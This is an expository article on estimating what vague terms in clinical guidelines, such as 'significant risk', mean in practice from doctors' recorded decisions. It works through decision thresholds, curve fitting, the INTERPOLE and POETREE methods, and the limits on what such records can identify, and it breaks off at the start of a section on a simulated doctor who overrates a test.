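# Learning What Vague Terms in Clinical Guidelines Mean from Doctors' Recorded Decisions

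## What guidelines leave to the practitioner

A clinical guideline is a published set of recommendations for the care of people with a particular condition. Panels of doctors and researchers write guidelines, usually for a professional society or a government body, after reviewing studies of the condition's tests and treatments. In a 1992 report, the US Institute of Medicine defined guidelines as "systematically developed statements to assist practitioner and patient decisions". *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Woolf, Schünemann and colleagues, 2012) dates the modern age of guidelines from that report. The word "assist" is accurate, because a guideline reduces the number of choices a doctor has to make but still leaves some to the doctor alone.

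Many guidelines include a decision tree, which doctors often call an "algorithm". For each patient, the doctor starts at the top, answers a question at each branch, and ends at an action such as a test, a drug or a referral. Some branches depend on a number, and others on a vague term such as "significant risk". A vague term is a condition with no stated cut-off, on which competent practitioners can differ. There, each practitioner supplies the cut-off, often without noticing.

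Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have tried to recover those missing cut-offs from medical records, which show what doctors knew about a patient and what they then did. If most doctors order a follow-up test once the chance of disease passes 10 per cent, then 10 per cent is in some sense what "significant" means to them, though most of the difficulty is in specifying that sense.

### Branches with and without numbers

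The decision tree, or algorithm, is often the part of a guideline that doctors use. Two American guidelines on stable heart disease came out in 2012, one with 28 recommendations on diagnosis and the other with 48 on management. Kussmaul, the cardiologist who wrote the accompanying editorial, found this daunting. MDedge's *Algorithms Enhance Clinical Value* reports Kussmaul's advice to "go straight to the algorithms".

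*Management of Stable Ischemic Heart Disease* (Qaseem, Fihn and colleagues, 2012), written for the American College of Physicians, includes a management tree in which some branches depend on a number and others on the doctor's judgment. Suppose a patient has high blood pressure and angina, the chest pain that comes when narrowed arteries supply too little blood to the heart muscle. For the blood pressure, the doctor prescribes drugs if the reading is still 140/90 or above after a programme of diet and exercise, so two doctors with the same reading will make the same choice. For the angina, the doctor starts the patient on a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and then reaches a box labelled "Successful treatment?" If the answer is no, the doctor adds or substitutes another drug and returns to the same question. The tree gives no figure for success, so a patient whose attacks have fallen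 from five a week to two could go down either branch. Further along, the doctor may consider surgery or a stent if symptoms persist despite an "adequate trial" of drugs, which also has no figure attached.

The same tree has a branch for "serious contraindication", a contraindication being a reason not to give a drug, but the chart again doesn't define "serious". Qaseem and colleagues could give a cut-off when they had one. In a footnote on one class of cholesterol drug, they write that a blood triglyceride level of 200 mg/dL makes the drug relatively inadvisable and a level of 500 mg/dL rules it out.

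In *Explaining by Imitating*, a machine-learning paper on learning from doctors' decisions, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) use as examples the heart guideline and an earlier one, the American College of Physicians' *Diagnosis and Treatment of Low Back Pain* (2007). They write that guidelines drawn as trees usually have "vague elements that require the judgement of the practitioner", such as risks, side effects and improvements described only as significant, serious or potential. The back pain guideline relies on the word "suspicion" without giving the probabilities that "low" or "any" suspicion stand for. A doctor with a low suspicion of cancer or fracture can reasonably put off imaging and try treatment first, but should investigate at once on any suspicion of cauda equina syndrome, in which something crushes the nerves at the base of the spine.

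(Neither guideline is current advice. The American College of Physicians treats all its guidelines as withdrawn five years after publication, or sooner if an update appears. They matter here for their form.)

A doctor who looks up "contraindication" from a decision tree in the drug's own label may well find another vague term. Andrikyan and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics*, extracted 3,999 contraindications from the official prescribing documents for 158 drugs in the three countries. They rated a term clear if they could safely assume that nearly all prescribers would agree on whether it applied to a given patient. They rated 26.8 per cent of the terms unclear. The share was highest for terms about the liver, at 75.7 per cent, and only 4.9 per cent for those about the immune system. One unclear term was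 any condition "considered a significant risk factor for major bleeding", which leaves the prescriber to decide what is significant and what is major. A second analyst re-rated a tenth of the terms and agreed on clarity 96.8 per cent of the time. However, both analysts were predicting how prescribers would read the terms, and testing prescribers directly could produce a higher or lower figure.

### Why panels leave room

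Guidelines are often vague because the evidence is thin. Woolf and colleagues describe how panel members, when studies leave a question open, rely on clinical experience, the seriousness of the condition, and the harms of acting or of waiting. Experts can disagree even when the data are good. Researchers have run several randomised trials of mammography, but for two decades experts who disagreed about the trials' methods drew different conclusions about how many deaths screening prevents at different ages. A panel split in this way can say that the evidence is insufficient, or it can choose a word that every member will accept. A fair number of vague terms probably come from this kind of compromise.

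Other cases stay open even when everybody accepts the numbers. Woolf and colleagues call these "close calls" and give the example of radiation for prostate cancer, which can cause urinary incontinence. A patient or an oncologist who thinks mostly about the cancer may find that risk acceptable, while someone who cares more about quality of life than about length of life may refuse the treatment, and neither is mistaken. The panel can decide for patients, which risks paternalism and misjudging their preferences, or it can leave the decision to doctor and patient. If it leaves the decision to them, it has omitted the cut-off deliberately, and filling it in with the average of what doctors do would defeat the panel's intention.

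In the heart disease guideline, vague terms appear even in recommendations with clear evidence behind them. Qaseem and colleagues kept only statements for which they judged that the evidence made the balance of benefit and harm very clear, yet those statements include "unacceptable side effects" and an exercise test "when clinically indicated". The panel was sure that beta-blockers help people with angina in general, but a trial result does not settle whether a particular patient's fatigue is a good enough reason to stop them.

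### What vague wording does to treatment

Finding in the records that doctors follow vague recommendations less often than clear ones, as one would expect, would not prove that the wording was the cause. Panels may write vaguely where the evidence is poor, and doctors would then have better reasons to ignore those recommendations. Compliance is also hard to score, because anyone checking whether a doctor followed a vague recommendation must, like the doctor, choose a cut-off for what counts as following it.

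Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-informed language*, asked 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students in German-speaking countries how they would use a treatment, varying only the wording of the recommendation, strong or weak. For a strong recommendation, 87.3 per cent said they would treat all eligible patients, compared with 8.6 per cent for a weak one. The other responses to the weak recommendation were split almost evenly between treating selected patients and only considering treatment. Asked how many patients out of 100 they would treat, respondents gave a mean of 88 for the strong recommendation and 46 for the weak. Their answers also varied more for the weak recommendation, with a standard deviation of about 25 patients compared with about 14 for the strong one. A quarter of the sample felt they could not give a number for "weak".

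A panel wants some spread in treatment decisions after a weak recommendation, because such a recommendation signals that benefits and harms are close and that different patients may reasonably choose differently. But every respondent in this survey considered the same hypothetical hundred patients, so the spread is between doctors. A patient's chance of treatment would depend on which doctor they happened to see. The respondents were volunteers reporting their intentions in an online form, and the survey varied the strength of a recommendation, which differs somewhat from a vague condition inside one. Even so, the results show that doctors can respond very differently to the same familiar word.

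Not all doctors want the gaps filled. In *Development and Qualitative Evaluation of a Decision Support Tool*, van Til, Kip and colleagues (2025) built software for paediatric rheumatologists treating juvenile arthritis. These doctors have clear guidance on when to start the newer biologic drugs but very little on when to stop them once the disease is inactive, and about three in four children have a flare within a year of stopping. Eleven rheumatologists tried the tool. About half were content with terms such as "clinically inactive disease", since clinicians already apply slightly different criteria in practice. The others wanted exact definitions so that everyone would use the tool in the same way. The developers mostly sided with the second group, defining their terms as narrowly as they could and dropping "treatment period" because nobody could define it precisely. That seems right for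 a tool of this kind. A doctor can work with a loose term at the bedside, but when users enter their own readings of it into a shared calculation, the result no longer means the same thing to all of them.

### The threshold behind the word

A simple piece of decision theory shows what a term like "significant risk" stands in for. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought it into medicine in the 1970s. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p, and the doctor must either treat or not. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, compared with leaving that patient untreated. Let H be the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have it. Treatment then brings a gain of B with probability p and a loss of H with probability 1 − p, so its expected value, compared with doing nothing, is

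pB − (1 − p)H.

The doctor should treat when this is above zero, that is, when pB > (1 − p)H. Collecting the terms in p gives p(H + B) > H, and therefore

p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the optimal threshold, the probability at which expected benefit and expected harm are equal. If H is 1 and B is 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. If 100 patients each have a 5 per cent risk, treatment helps five of them by 19 units each and harms the other 95 by one unit each, so total benefit and total harm are both 95 units. The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

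In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) use more realistic numbers for a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They suppose that 95 per cent of patients with a missed cancer will die or suffer severe illness, against 15 per cent of those whose cancer doctors find, so B is 80. Operating on a benign tumour causes serious complications in 5 per cent of patients, so H is 5. The threshold is 5/85, or about 6 per cent, which means that finding one cancer is worth sixteen unnecessary operations. Someone more afraid of missing a cancer might set the threshold as low as 1 per cent.

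In that example, raising the cut-off from 6 to 31 per cent reduces the share of benign tumours the model flags from 39 to 15 per cent, and the share of cancers from 98 to 88 per cent. The higher cut-off misclassified the fewest patients in the data set, but choosing it for that reason is a value judgement, even if it looks neutral and scientific. Wynants and colleagues point out that a researcher who minimises misclassification is assuming that a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation are equally bad, which hardly anybody believes.

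The formula also explains the two uses of "suspicion" in back pain. Missing cauda equina syndrome is disastrous and a scan does little harm, so B is much larger than H, the threshold is close to zero, and "any suspicion" describes it well. It also shows why one threshold will rarely suit every clinic. Surgery needs a higher threshold than a scan. Where waiting lists are long, each false alarm delays somebody who is ill, which raises H. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors tend to value outcomes differently from patients, whose views ultimately matter more.

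So a doctor applying a vague term has to both estimate p for the patient and weigh H against B. Suppose three doctors see the same patient at a branch marked "significant risk". The first estimates the risk at 8 per cent, has a threshold of 5 per cent for acting, and orders the test. The second also estimates 8 per cent but has a threshold of 10, and doesn't order it. The third has a threshold of 5 but estimates the risk at 4, and doesn't order it either. The records show the same decision for the second and third doctors, although the second disagrees with the first about values and the third disagrees about the patient's risk. More caution about missed disease would change the second doctor's decision, while the third doctor needs better information about the patient.

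Doctors make this separation when asked. While building the arthritis tool, van Til and colleagues interviewed ten Dutch rheumatologists about how they decide to stop a biologic drug. The doctors spoke separately of the chance that the child would flare and of how much risk of a flare they and the family would accept. They also weighed the chance that continuing the drug would prevent a flare. This last judgement is part of B, because a treatment that may not work has a smaller expected benefit. For a child with no risk factors, the earliest point at which these doctors would stop the drug ranged from 9 to 15 months of inactive disease. We can't tell from the range alone which of the three judgements they differed on.

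### Learning from what doctors did

In the standard machine learning setting for this kind of problem, the data are demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of observations and actions. For example, a doctor saw a test result, ordered a scan, saw the scan result, and made a diagnosis. The researcher assumes the actions come from a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action for each patient history. The rule uses probabilities because the same doctor may treat two similar patients differently on different days.

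The most direct way to estimate a policy is behavioural cloning, a form of ordinary supervised learning in which the researcher trains a model to predict each recorded action from what the doctor had seen. It requires no theory of why the doctor acted, and when the doctor can see everything relevant, the resulting model may be easy to read. Usually, though, the doctor can't see the disease itself and has to build up a picture of it over several visits. Models that handle whole histories tend to be recurrent neural networks, and Hüyük and colleagues complain that hardly anyone can interpret the internal state of these networks. Such a model may predict the next scan very well without showing a clinician what "significant risk" means.

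Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a doctor's goals from recorded choices. It assumes that the choices were the best available, or nearly so, for achieving those goals, and searches for a reward function (a score for each combination of patient state and action) that would make them so. In the one-step problem above, the rewards are just H and B. A doctor who starts treating at 5 per cent acts as if B were nineteen times H, and the method finds that ratio by solving the threshold formula. Hüyük and colleagues object that real doctors may not act optimally and may misjudge the probabilities, in which case the method will attribute their errors to their values. They also object that a list of rewards does not show what the doctor does with a given patient unless someone solves the whole decision problem again.

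Hüyük and colleagues' alternative is to learn a policy that a clinician can read. The policy describes a doctor in terms of beliefs and decision boundaries. Beliefs are the probabilities the doctor is modelled as giving to each possible state of the patient, and decision boundaries mark the beliefs at which one action becomes more likely than another. If the only states are healthy and diseased, a boundary is a threshold on the probability of disease. The method does not assume that the beliefs are accurate or that the actions are optimal. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that it could show objectively how practitioners commonly resolve the vague parts of a guideline. They illustrate this with a constructed diagnosis tree in which the second test depends on a "significant risk". They claim only to give a readable account of how a doctor in effect behaves, not to recover the doctor's real intentions.

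Much of the medical research uses a simpler method. The researcher computes each patient's predicted risk with a risk calculator, plots the share of patients who received treatment at each level of risk, and fits an S-shaped curve to the points, usually by logistic regression. In the simplest version, the log-odds of treatment are a + b × risk, so half of patients get the treatment when the predicted risk is −a/b. This risk is the 50 per cent point. If a is −2.4 and b is 0.3 for each percentage point of risk, the 50 per cent point is 8 per cent. Patients at 4 per cent risk then have a 23 per cent chance of treatment, and patients at 12 per cent risk have a 77 per cent chance.

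Researchers often take the risk at which half of patients are treated as the revealed threshold, the threshold estimated from recorded decisions. There is a reasonable argument for this. Suppose all the doctors treat above 8 per cent, but each privately estimates the patient's risk, and these estimates scatter evenly above and below the calculator's figure. When the calculator puts a patient at exactly 8 per cent, half the private estimates will be above the threshold and half below, so half of such patients will be treated.

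The argument depends on both assumptions, and either can easily fail. If doctors habitually judge the risk to be twice what the calculator gives, a true threshold of 10 per cent will appear in the data as 5 per cent, the calculated risk at which half of patients are treated. If half of the doctors treat above 4 per cent and the other half above 12, the treatment rate will stay at one half between 4 and 12, and a fitted curve will cross that rate near 8, a threshold that no doctor in the data uses. A shallow curve gives some warning of a problem, but it may arise either because doctors disagree with one another or because they respond to something the calculator leaves out, such as a patient's wishes.

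### Doing, meaning and what ought to be done

People who put a number on a vague term may be looking for any of three thresholds, which need not match. A revealed threshold estimates what practitioners do. A stated threshold, the one a practitioner gives when asked, is the natural evidence of what they mean by the term. The optimal threshold reflects what practitioners should do, and nobody can calculate it without putting values on benefit and harm.

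Doctors' decisions can differ from what they mean by a term for ordinary reasons. A doctor may believe that "significant" starts at 10 per cent and still order the test at 4, because the patient is frightened or the hospital has a protocol. The same can happen with "high" in guidance on which hospital patients are at "high risk" of blood clots. Answers to direct questions are not fully reliable either. In the survey by Griebenow and colleagues, even respondents who said they would give a strongly recommended treatment to all eligible patients did not always mean every patient. When they gave a number, figures around 80 out of 100 were not unusual.

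The arthritis tool shows that users can easily confuse the three. A rheumatologist enters a child's details and sees a pie chart of how likely other rheumatologists would be to stop the drug. Van Til and colleagues derived the chart from a survey in which doctors judged invented cases, so it shows what doctors say they would do, although it looks like a report of practice. Some users took it as advice. One remarked that in a case where the tool surely couldn't recommend stopping, "still, 25% say to stop". Two others doubted that their colleagues' judgements had any place in their own decisions.

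Their point applies to revealed thresholds generally. If doctors treat at a probability of 5 per cent, the formula implies that they weigh the benefit of treating one case as equal to the harm of nineteen needless treatments. Putting that ratio back into the formula to find the best threshold will always give 5 per cent, even if treating at 5 per cent serves patients badly. Judging the threshold requires values for H and B from a source other than the doctors' decisions, such as treatment outcomes and patients' preferences.

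## Learning what "significant risk" means in a two-step diagnosis

A simple invented example shows most of what estimating a revealed threshold depends on. In an appendix to *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük and colleagues describe a disease with two sub-types, Disease-A and Disease-B. Doctors give every new patient a general test for the disease and then decide whether there is a "significant risk" that the patient has it. If not, they declare the patient healthy and stop. If so, they order another test to find the sub-type. The decision tree for these steps doesn't give the level of risk that counts as significant.

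The case is hypothetical. Hüyük and colleagues used no patient data for it and report no threshold. Their diagram has question marks in place of the risk after the general test and the probability of ordering the sub-type test. The appendix explains how INTERPOLE, the method they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2021, could replace those question marks with numbers, given records of what doctors did. The method is easiest to follow with figures, but the appendix has none, so all the figures for this disease below are illustrative and not theirs.

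### From a test result to a belief

INTERPOLE starts from a list of states that a patient might be in. In this example, the states are newly arrived, healthy, diseased, having Disease-A and having Disease-B. The doctor can't see the state directly, only the test results. The transition probabilities, T, give the chance that a patient moves from one state to another after an action. The observation probabilities, O, give the chance of each test result in each state. Statisticians call this setup an input-output hidden Markov model, where the inputs are the doctor's actions.

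The probability that a patient "moves" from newly arrived to diseased is the share of new patients who have the disease. The move is a bookkeeping device and does not mean that the test caused the disease.

After an action a and a result z, the model replaces the doctor's old belief b with a new one, b′, by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(z | a, s′) × Σₛ b(s) T(s′ | s, a) ÷ N.

The sum is the probability of being in state s′ before the result is known. The formula multiplies it by the probability of seeing that result in s′, and N scales the new probabilities so that they add up to one.

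Suppose 20 per cent of new patients have the disease. The general test is positive in 80 per cent of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and in 20 per cent of healthy patients (its false-positive rate). Of 1,000 new patients, 200 have the disease, and 160 of them test positive. Of the 800 healthy patients, 160 also test positive. After a positive result, the doctor's belief that the patient has the disease is therefore 160/320, or 50 per cent. Of the 680 patients who test negative, 40 have the disease, so the belief after a negative result is about 6 per cent.

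### From a belief to an action

The other half of the model connects beliefs to actions. INTERPOLE gives each action a a mean vector, μₐ, which is a list of numbers with one entry per state, like a belief. The closer the doctor's belief is to an action's mean vector, compared with the mean vectors of the other actions, the more likely the doctor is to take that action:

π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − μₐ‖²) ÷ Σₐ′ exp(−η‖b − μₐ′‖²).

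Here ‖b − μₐ‖² is the squared distance between the two lists, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. The number η, called the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the doctor favours the action whose mean is nearest. If η is zero, every action is equally likely whatever the doctor believes. If η is very large, the doctor almost always takes the action with the nearest mean.

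After the general test there are only two options, ordering the sub-type test or declaring the patient healthy. Write p for the believed risk of disease, so that the belief is 1 − p on healthy and p on diseased. Let the mean for ordering the sub-type test have m₁ on diseased and 1 − m₁ on healthy, and let the mean for stopping have m₀ and 1 − m₀, with m₁ larger than m₀. The squared distances are then 2(p − m₁)² and 2(p − m₀)². Ordering the test is the likelier action when

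(p − m₁)² < (p − m₀)².

Multiplying out and cancelling p² leaves m₁² − m₀² < 2p(m₁ − m₀), and dividing by 2(m₁ − m₀) gives

p > (m₁ + m₀)/2.

The threshold is the midpoint of the two means. If m₁ is 0.5 and m₀ is 0.1, "significant risk" starts at 30 per cent. With η at 10, the formula gives a patient with a positive result a 96 per cent chance of the sub-type test and a patient with a negative result a 2 per cent chance.

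The appendix states the midpoint rule on the condition that m₁ is larger than m₀. The rule also requires both means to have all their weight on healthy and diseased, as assumed above. The model has five states, and a mean vector can put weight on the other three. Suppose the mean for ordering the test is 0.3 on healthy, 0.5 on diseased and 0.1 on each sub-type, while the mean for stopping is unchanged. The entries for diseased are still 0.5 and 0.1, so the midpoint is still 30 per cent, but the two distances are now equal at a risk of 37 per cent. Anyone calculating a threshold from a fitted model should therefore use the whole vectors.

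A doctor's choice depends on how far their belief is from each action's mean compared with the others, so an action's mean is not the typical belief of a doctor who takes it. In the example, a doctor who puts the risk at 71 per cent is further from the testing mean of 0.5 than one who puts it at 50 per cent, but is more likely to order the test because the mean for stopping is even further away. Means can even lie outside the range of possible beliefs. In one simulation, Hüyük and colleagues set them at 0.5 and 1.3 so that the simulated doctor makes a diagnosis at 90 per cent confidence.

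With two states and two actions, the rule gives the same S-shaped curve as the simpler medical studies, with the threshold at its 50 per cent point. The log-odds of ordering the sub-type test are 4η(m₁ − m₀) times the difference between p and the midpoint of m₀ and m₁. In the example, this is 16(p − 0.3). The simpler studies take p from a risk calculator, while here it is a belief estimated along with the rest of the model.

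The formula also shows that η and the means can't be determined separately here. Means of 0.4 and 0.2 with η at 20 produce the same behaviour as means of 0.5 and 0.1 with η at 10. The midpoint is 0.3 in both cases, so the threshold doesn't change. When Hüyük and colleagues fitted the model to real decisions about ordering brain scans, again with two actions, they set η to 1 and let the distance between the means account for how erratic the doctors were.

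### How a decision tree fits in

A guideline's decision tree is a special case of this model. If each state always produces the same result, and different states produce different results, then after every test the doctor's belief is 100 per cent on the patient's actual state. The model becomes a finite-state machine, which is a list of positions with a rule for moving between them according to the input. A decision tree is a finite-state machine in which no path returns to an earlier position.

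The angina chart in the American College of Physicians' heart guideline loops back to the question about successful treatment, so it isn't strictly a tree by this definition. This isn't a problem because the model allows loops.

When results are uncertain, the model assigns probabilities to several points in the tree where the patient could be, and it updates the probability of each path with every result. This lets it include the box marked "significant risk", which a conventional tree treats as a yes-or-no question. The model splits the box into a probability of disease and a probability of acting on it.

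### Fitting the model to records

The data are the doctors' demonstrations. The unknowns are the transition and observation probabilities, the starting belief, the mean vectors and η, although the researcher may fix some of these in advance. For any guess at the unknowns, the model gives a probability for the full set of demonstrations, which is the probability of the test results multiplied by the probability of the doctors' actions given the beliefs they would have held at the time. INTERPOLE looks for the guess that makes the demonstrations most probable, after allowing for any prior opinion about the unknowns.

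The unknowns can't be estimated in one step because the states are hidden. The researcher could estimate the test's accuracy by counting if they knew which patients were diseased, but they need the accuracy to work out how likely each patient is to be diseased. The expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard tool in statistics, handles this by starting with a guess at the unknowns and using it to calculate how probable each sequence of hidden states is for each patient. It then revises the guess to fit those probabilities and repeats both steps.

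INTERPOLE's fitting method resembles expectation-maximisation but differs in how it updates its guess each round. In the textbook algorithm, a formula often gives the best new guess directly. INTERPOLE has no simple formula for this, because changing the accuracy of the test changes every belief that follows from it, and so every action probability. Instead, it takes small steps in whichever direction improves the fit. Hüyük and colleagues start the transition and observation probabilities at random values and the mean vectors nearly identical, and stop after 100 rounds without improvement.

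INTERPOLE estimates the disease model and the mean vectors jointly, so the doctors' actions, as well as the test results, help to determine the observation probabilities. If doctors behave as if a test were more accurate than it is, the estimated beliefs can move towards theirs. Hüyük and colleagues also compare INTERPOLE with a more cautious procedure, which fits the disease model to the test results alone, holds it fixed, and then fits the mean vectors. That procedure assumes that doctors hold the beliefs that the test results justify.

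### Why boundaries rather than rewards

Hüyük and colleagues also give a computational reason, in two propositions, for preferring decision boundaries to inverse reinforcement learning. When the patient's state is hidden, using a reward function makes the fitting hard, while using mean vectors keeps it manageable.

Fitting a reward to a doctor's decisions is difficult because it requires looking ahead. For a doctor who maximises a reward, the value of a sub-type test depends on what the doctor would do after each possible result and, in a longer illness, on every later test and result. With two actions and two results per visit, each visit multiplies the number of possible futures by four, so ten visits give about a million. Some methods avoid listing them all, but the general problem is known to be intractable, and a fitting procedure has to solve it again whenever it adjusts a reward or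 the accuracy of a test. Mean vectors avoid this problem because the action rule uses only the current belief and a few distances. It's also easy to calculate how a small change in any of the unknowns would change the result. For the reward-based methods in their experiments, Hüyük and colleagues had to use a separate planning program and a random search that made small changes to the parameters and averaged over the later part of the search.

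Leaving the rewards out loses some information, because a boundary of 30 per cent describes doctors only under the conditions in which they made their decisions. If the sub-type test became much safer, a researcher who knew how the doctors weighed harm against benefit could predict a lower threshold, but one who knew only the boundary would have to wait for new records. Still, the boundary seems the right thing to estimate for finding out what doctors treat as "significant".

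Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, later built a more general framework that covers both imitation and reward learning. It also allows for doctors who choose badly, hold biased beliefs or know their environment imperfectly.

### The gap between two results

In the worked example, the threshold came out at 30 per cent because the means were given. A researcher with only the records would have much less information.

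The general test has two possible results, so when doctors decide whether to order the sub-type test, they believe the patient's risk is either 6 per cent or 50 per cent. In the records, doctors order the sub-type test for 2 per cent of patients at the lower risk and 96 per cent at the higher. This shows only that the threshold lies somewhere between the two risks. The figure of 30 per cent comes from drawing INTERPOLE's particular S-shaped curve through the two points and finding where it crosses one half.

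Other curves fit just as well. Suppose the log-odds of ordering the test rise in a straight line with the log-odds of disease, instead of with the probability of disease. This is at least as natural an assumption, since Bayes' rule multiplies odds. This curve also passes exactly through 2 and 96 per cent, and it crosses one half at a risk of 22 per cent. The complementary log-log curve, a lopsided S used for some yes/no data, passes through the same two points and crosses one half at a risk of 37 per cent. Or the doctors may follow no smooth curve and order the test for everyone above a fixed risk, with occasional slips in both directions. In that case the fixed risk could be 10 per cent or 45 per cent.

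Even a million patient records would only make the 2 and the 96 more precise, and the gap between 6 and 50 would stay just as wide. The researcher can identify the threshold only by assuming the shape of the curve, and two points are too few to check that assumption.

A similar problem arises in measuring the senses. Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, studied tests of how small a difference in depth a person can see with two eyes. Experimenters usually fix the steepness of the response curve in advance because estimating it for each person takes far more trials, but a wrong steepness can bias the threshold. They can, however, choose what to show next and concentrate on the region where the person starts to fail. Researchers working from hospital records can't do the same, because they can't ask for more patients at a particular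 risk, such as 30 per cent.

Economists have studied what can be learned without assuming any shape. In the approach that Charles Manski began in the 1970s, the researcher assumes only, roughly, that people above the threshold act more than half the time and people below it less than half. Along with some other conditions, this can be enough to determine the model's parameters if at least one of the characteristics that explain the choice varies continuously, but it may not be if they all take only a few separate values. Komarova (2013), in *Binary choice models with discrete regressors*, worked out the tightest range that the data allow in that case. For the two-step diagnosis, the range is the whole gap from 6 to 50 per cent.

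An exception arises when doctors order the sub-type test for exactly half of the patients at some particular risk. Under the economists' assumption the threshold must be that risk, so it is known exactly. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026), in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, show that the standard estimator can still miss it. In any real sample the share will be slightly above or below one half by chance. If it is above, the estimator puts the threshold in the gap below that risk, and if it is below, in the gap above. The estimate keeps depending on chance however large the sample grows. They propose looking at how the estimate would vary between samples and keeping only the values that appear clearly more than half the time, which here leaves the one risk that both gaps share. They argue that such cases are common enough to matter, since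 people who are indifferent between two options would be expected to split evenly. A medical example would be a test result that leaves doctors undecided.

### What graded results add

Laboratories often report a number or a grade instead of a plain positive or negative. Suppose the general test has four grades. Of the 200 patients with the disease, 100 have a strong positive result, 60 a weak positive, 30 a weak negative and 10 a clear negative. Of the 800 healthy patients, 40 have a strong positive, 120 a weak positive, 240 a weak negative and 400 a clear negative. The totals for positive and negative are the same as before, but the doctor's belief that a patient has the disease can now be 71, 33, 11 or 2 per cent, depending on the grade.

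If the doctors follow INTERPOLE's rule with a threshold of 30 per cent, they order the sub-type test for 5 per cent of patients with a weak negative result and 63 per cent of those with a weak positive. Even without assuming a shape for the curve, the threshold must now lie between 11 and 33 per cent, a range of 22 percentage points instead of 44. The finer grades also make it possible to test the competing curves, which the yes/no results could not do because all the rules in the table below fitted them equally well.

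| Rule for ordering the sub-type test | Threshold | Share tested at 11% risk | Share tested at 33% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE's curve | 30% | 5% | 63% |
| Straight line in the log-odds of disease | 22% | 11% | 81% |
| Complementary log-log curve | 37% | 4% | 38% |
| Fixed cut-off with slips | 10% | 96% | 96% |
| Fixed cut-off with slips | 45% | 2% | 2% |

INTERPOLE's curve predicts that doctors would test about 113 of the 180 patients with a weak positive result, while the log-odds version predicts about 145. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so data from a thousand patients are enough to choose between the two.

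How much a finer scale helps depends on where the new beliefs fall. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, use the example of fasting blood sugar as a test for diabetes, in a population where a tenth of people have the disease. If doctors count 98 mg/dL or more as positive, a positive result raises the probability of diabetes from 10 to 57 per cent and a negative one lowers it to 5. Results between 93 and 98 are only 1.17 times as common in people with diabetes as in others, so if they are treated as a separate band, they raise the probability only to about 11 per cent, while results below 93 lower it to about 3. If doctors mostly act on the middle results, the threshold must lie between about 3 and 11 per cent, which is a useful answer. If they mostly don't, it lies somewhere between 11 and 57, and the researcher has learned rather little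 from the extra band.

The same example shows what goes wrong when the records are less detailed than what the doctor saw. A reading of exactly 98 is 2.68 times as common in people with diabetes as in people without it, which puts the patient's probability of diabetes at about 23 per cent. A researcher whose data contain only the word "positive" would estimate 57 per cent. If the doctor saw the number and decided to wait, the researcher would take the decision for a mistake or for evidence of a very high threshold, when it may have been neither.

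Differences in patients' risk before the test can also fill the gap. With the accuracy assumed for the general test, a positive result raises a prior risk of 10 per cent to 31 per cent, and a negative result lowers a prior risk of 40 per cent to 14 per cent. A test with two results can therefore produce beliefs throughout the range, provided the records include whatever made the doctor more worried about one patient than another. The tree in the appendix doesn't allow for this, because every patient starts from the same state with the same risk.

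### Cut-offs on the measurements themselves

*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) learns a decision tree directly from what the doctor observed, without estimating beliefs. At each branch, the program computes a weighted sum of the measurements and converts it into a probability of going one way or the other. Keeping only the largest weight gives a cut-off on a single measurement, such as temperature. The program starts with one branch and adds another only where that improves the tree's predictions on separate data. It also carries a summary of the patient's history from one visit to the next.

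Pace and colleagues object that methods like INTERPOLE need a list of states in advance and can handle only a few dimensions. They think this limits how well such methods predict and may prevent the data from identifying the policy. It is also hard to see how a test result leads to an action, because the boundary between actions is defined over beliefs, which nobody measures. A panel revising a guideline might well prefer a cut-off in mg/dL, which it could print unchanged.

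In the two-step diagnosis, however, a tree of this kind would learn only that doctors order the sub-type test after a positive result. That rule is correct, but it doesn't specify how large a risk counts as significant, so it wouldn't help with a different test or with patients who have a different prior risk. And if no patient in the records had a blood sugar between 93 and 98, the tree still couldn't determine where in that range the cut-off lies, because any value there would fit equally well.

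*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) instead proposes using readable models of doctors' behaviour to derive new treatment policies that stay close enough to existing practice for researchers to evaluate them on existing records. Such a policy is a proposal for what doctors should do, and it could be a good one even if it did not clarify what "significant" means.

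### When the beliefs are unknown as well

So far we have assumed that the two beliefs, 6 and 50 per cent, are known. In the yes/no version of the example, the records up to the point of decision contain only three numbers: 32 per cent of patients test positive, and doctors order the sub-type test for 96 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. The model has to fit five unknowns to these numbers: the prior risk, the test's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and the position and steepness of the curve.

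Suppose the prior risk is really 10 per cent, and the test has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 25 per cent. The share of positive results is again 32 per cent. But the risk is now 30 per cent after a positive result and under 1 per cent after a negative one, and INTERPOLE's curve, drawn through the same two treatment rates, crosses one half at a risk of 17 per cent instead of 30. The three numbers fit both accounts equally well.

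Follow-up would help, since about half of the patients who test positive have the disease on the first account and 30 per cent on the second. The tree as drawn includes no follow-up, because everyone who gets the sub-type test, including healthy patients, is diagnosed with Disease-A or Disease-B. A researcher could instead take the test's accuracy from published studies, but would have to assume that the doctors believed those studies. Hüyük and colleagues had a related problem when they simulated a doctor who overrates a test. They found that, during training, a change in the starting belief could offset a change in the test's supposed accuracy, so they gave the program the correct starting belief.

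## A simulated doctor who overrates a test

In the two-step diagnosis, the threshold that a researcher infers from the records depends on what the doctors believed about the test. Hüyük and colleagues tried INTERPOLE on a simulated doctor whose beliefs and threshold they knew because they had programmed them. They call this case BIAS because the simulated doctor overrates the test.

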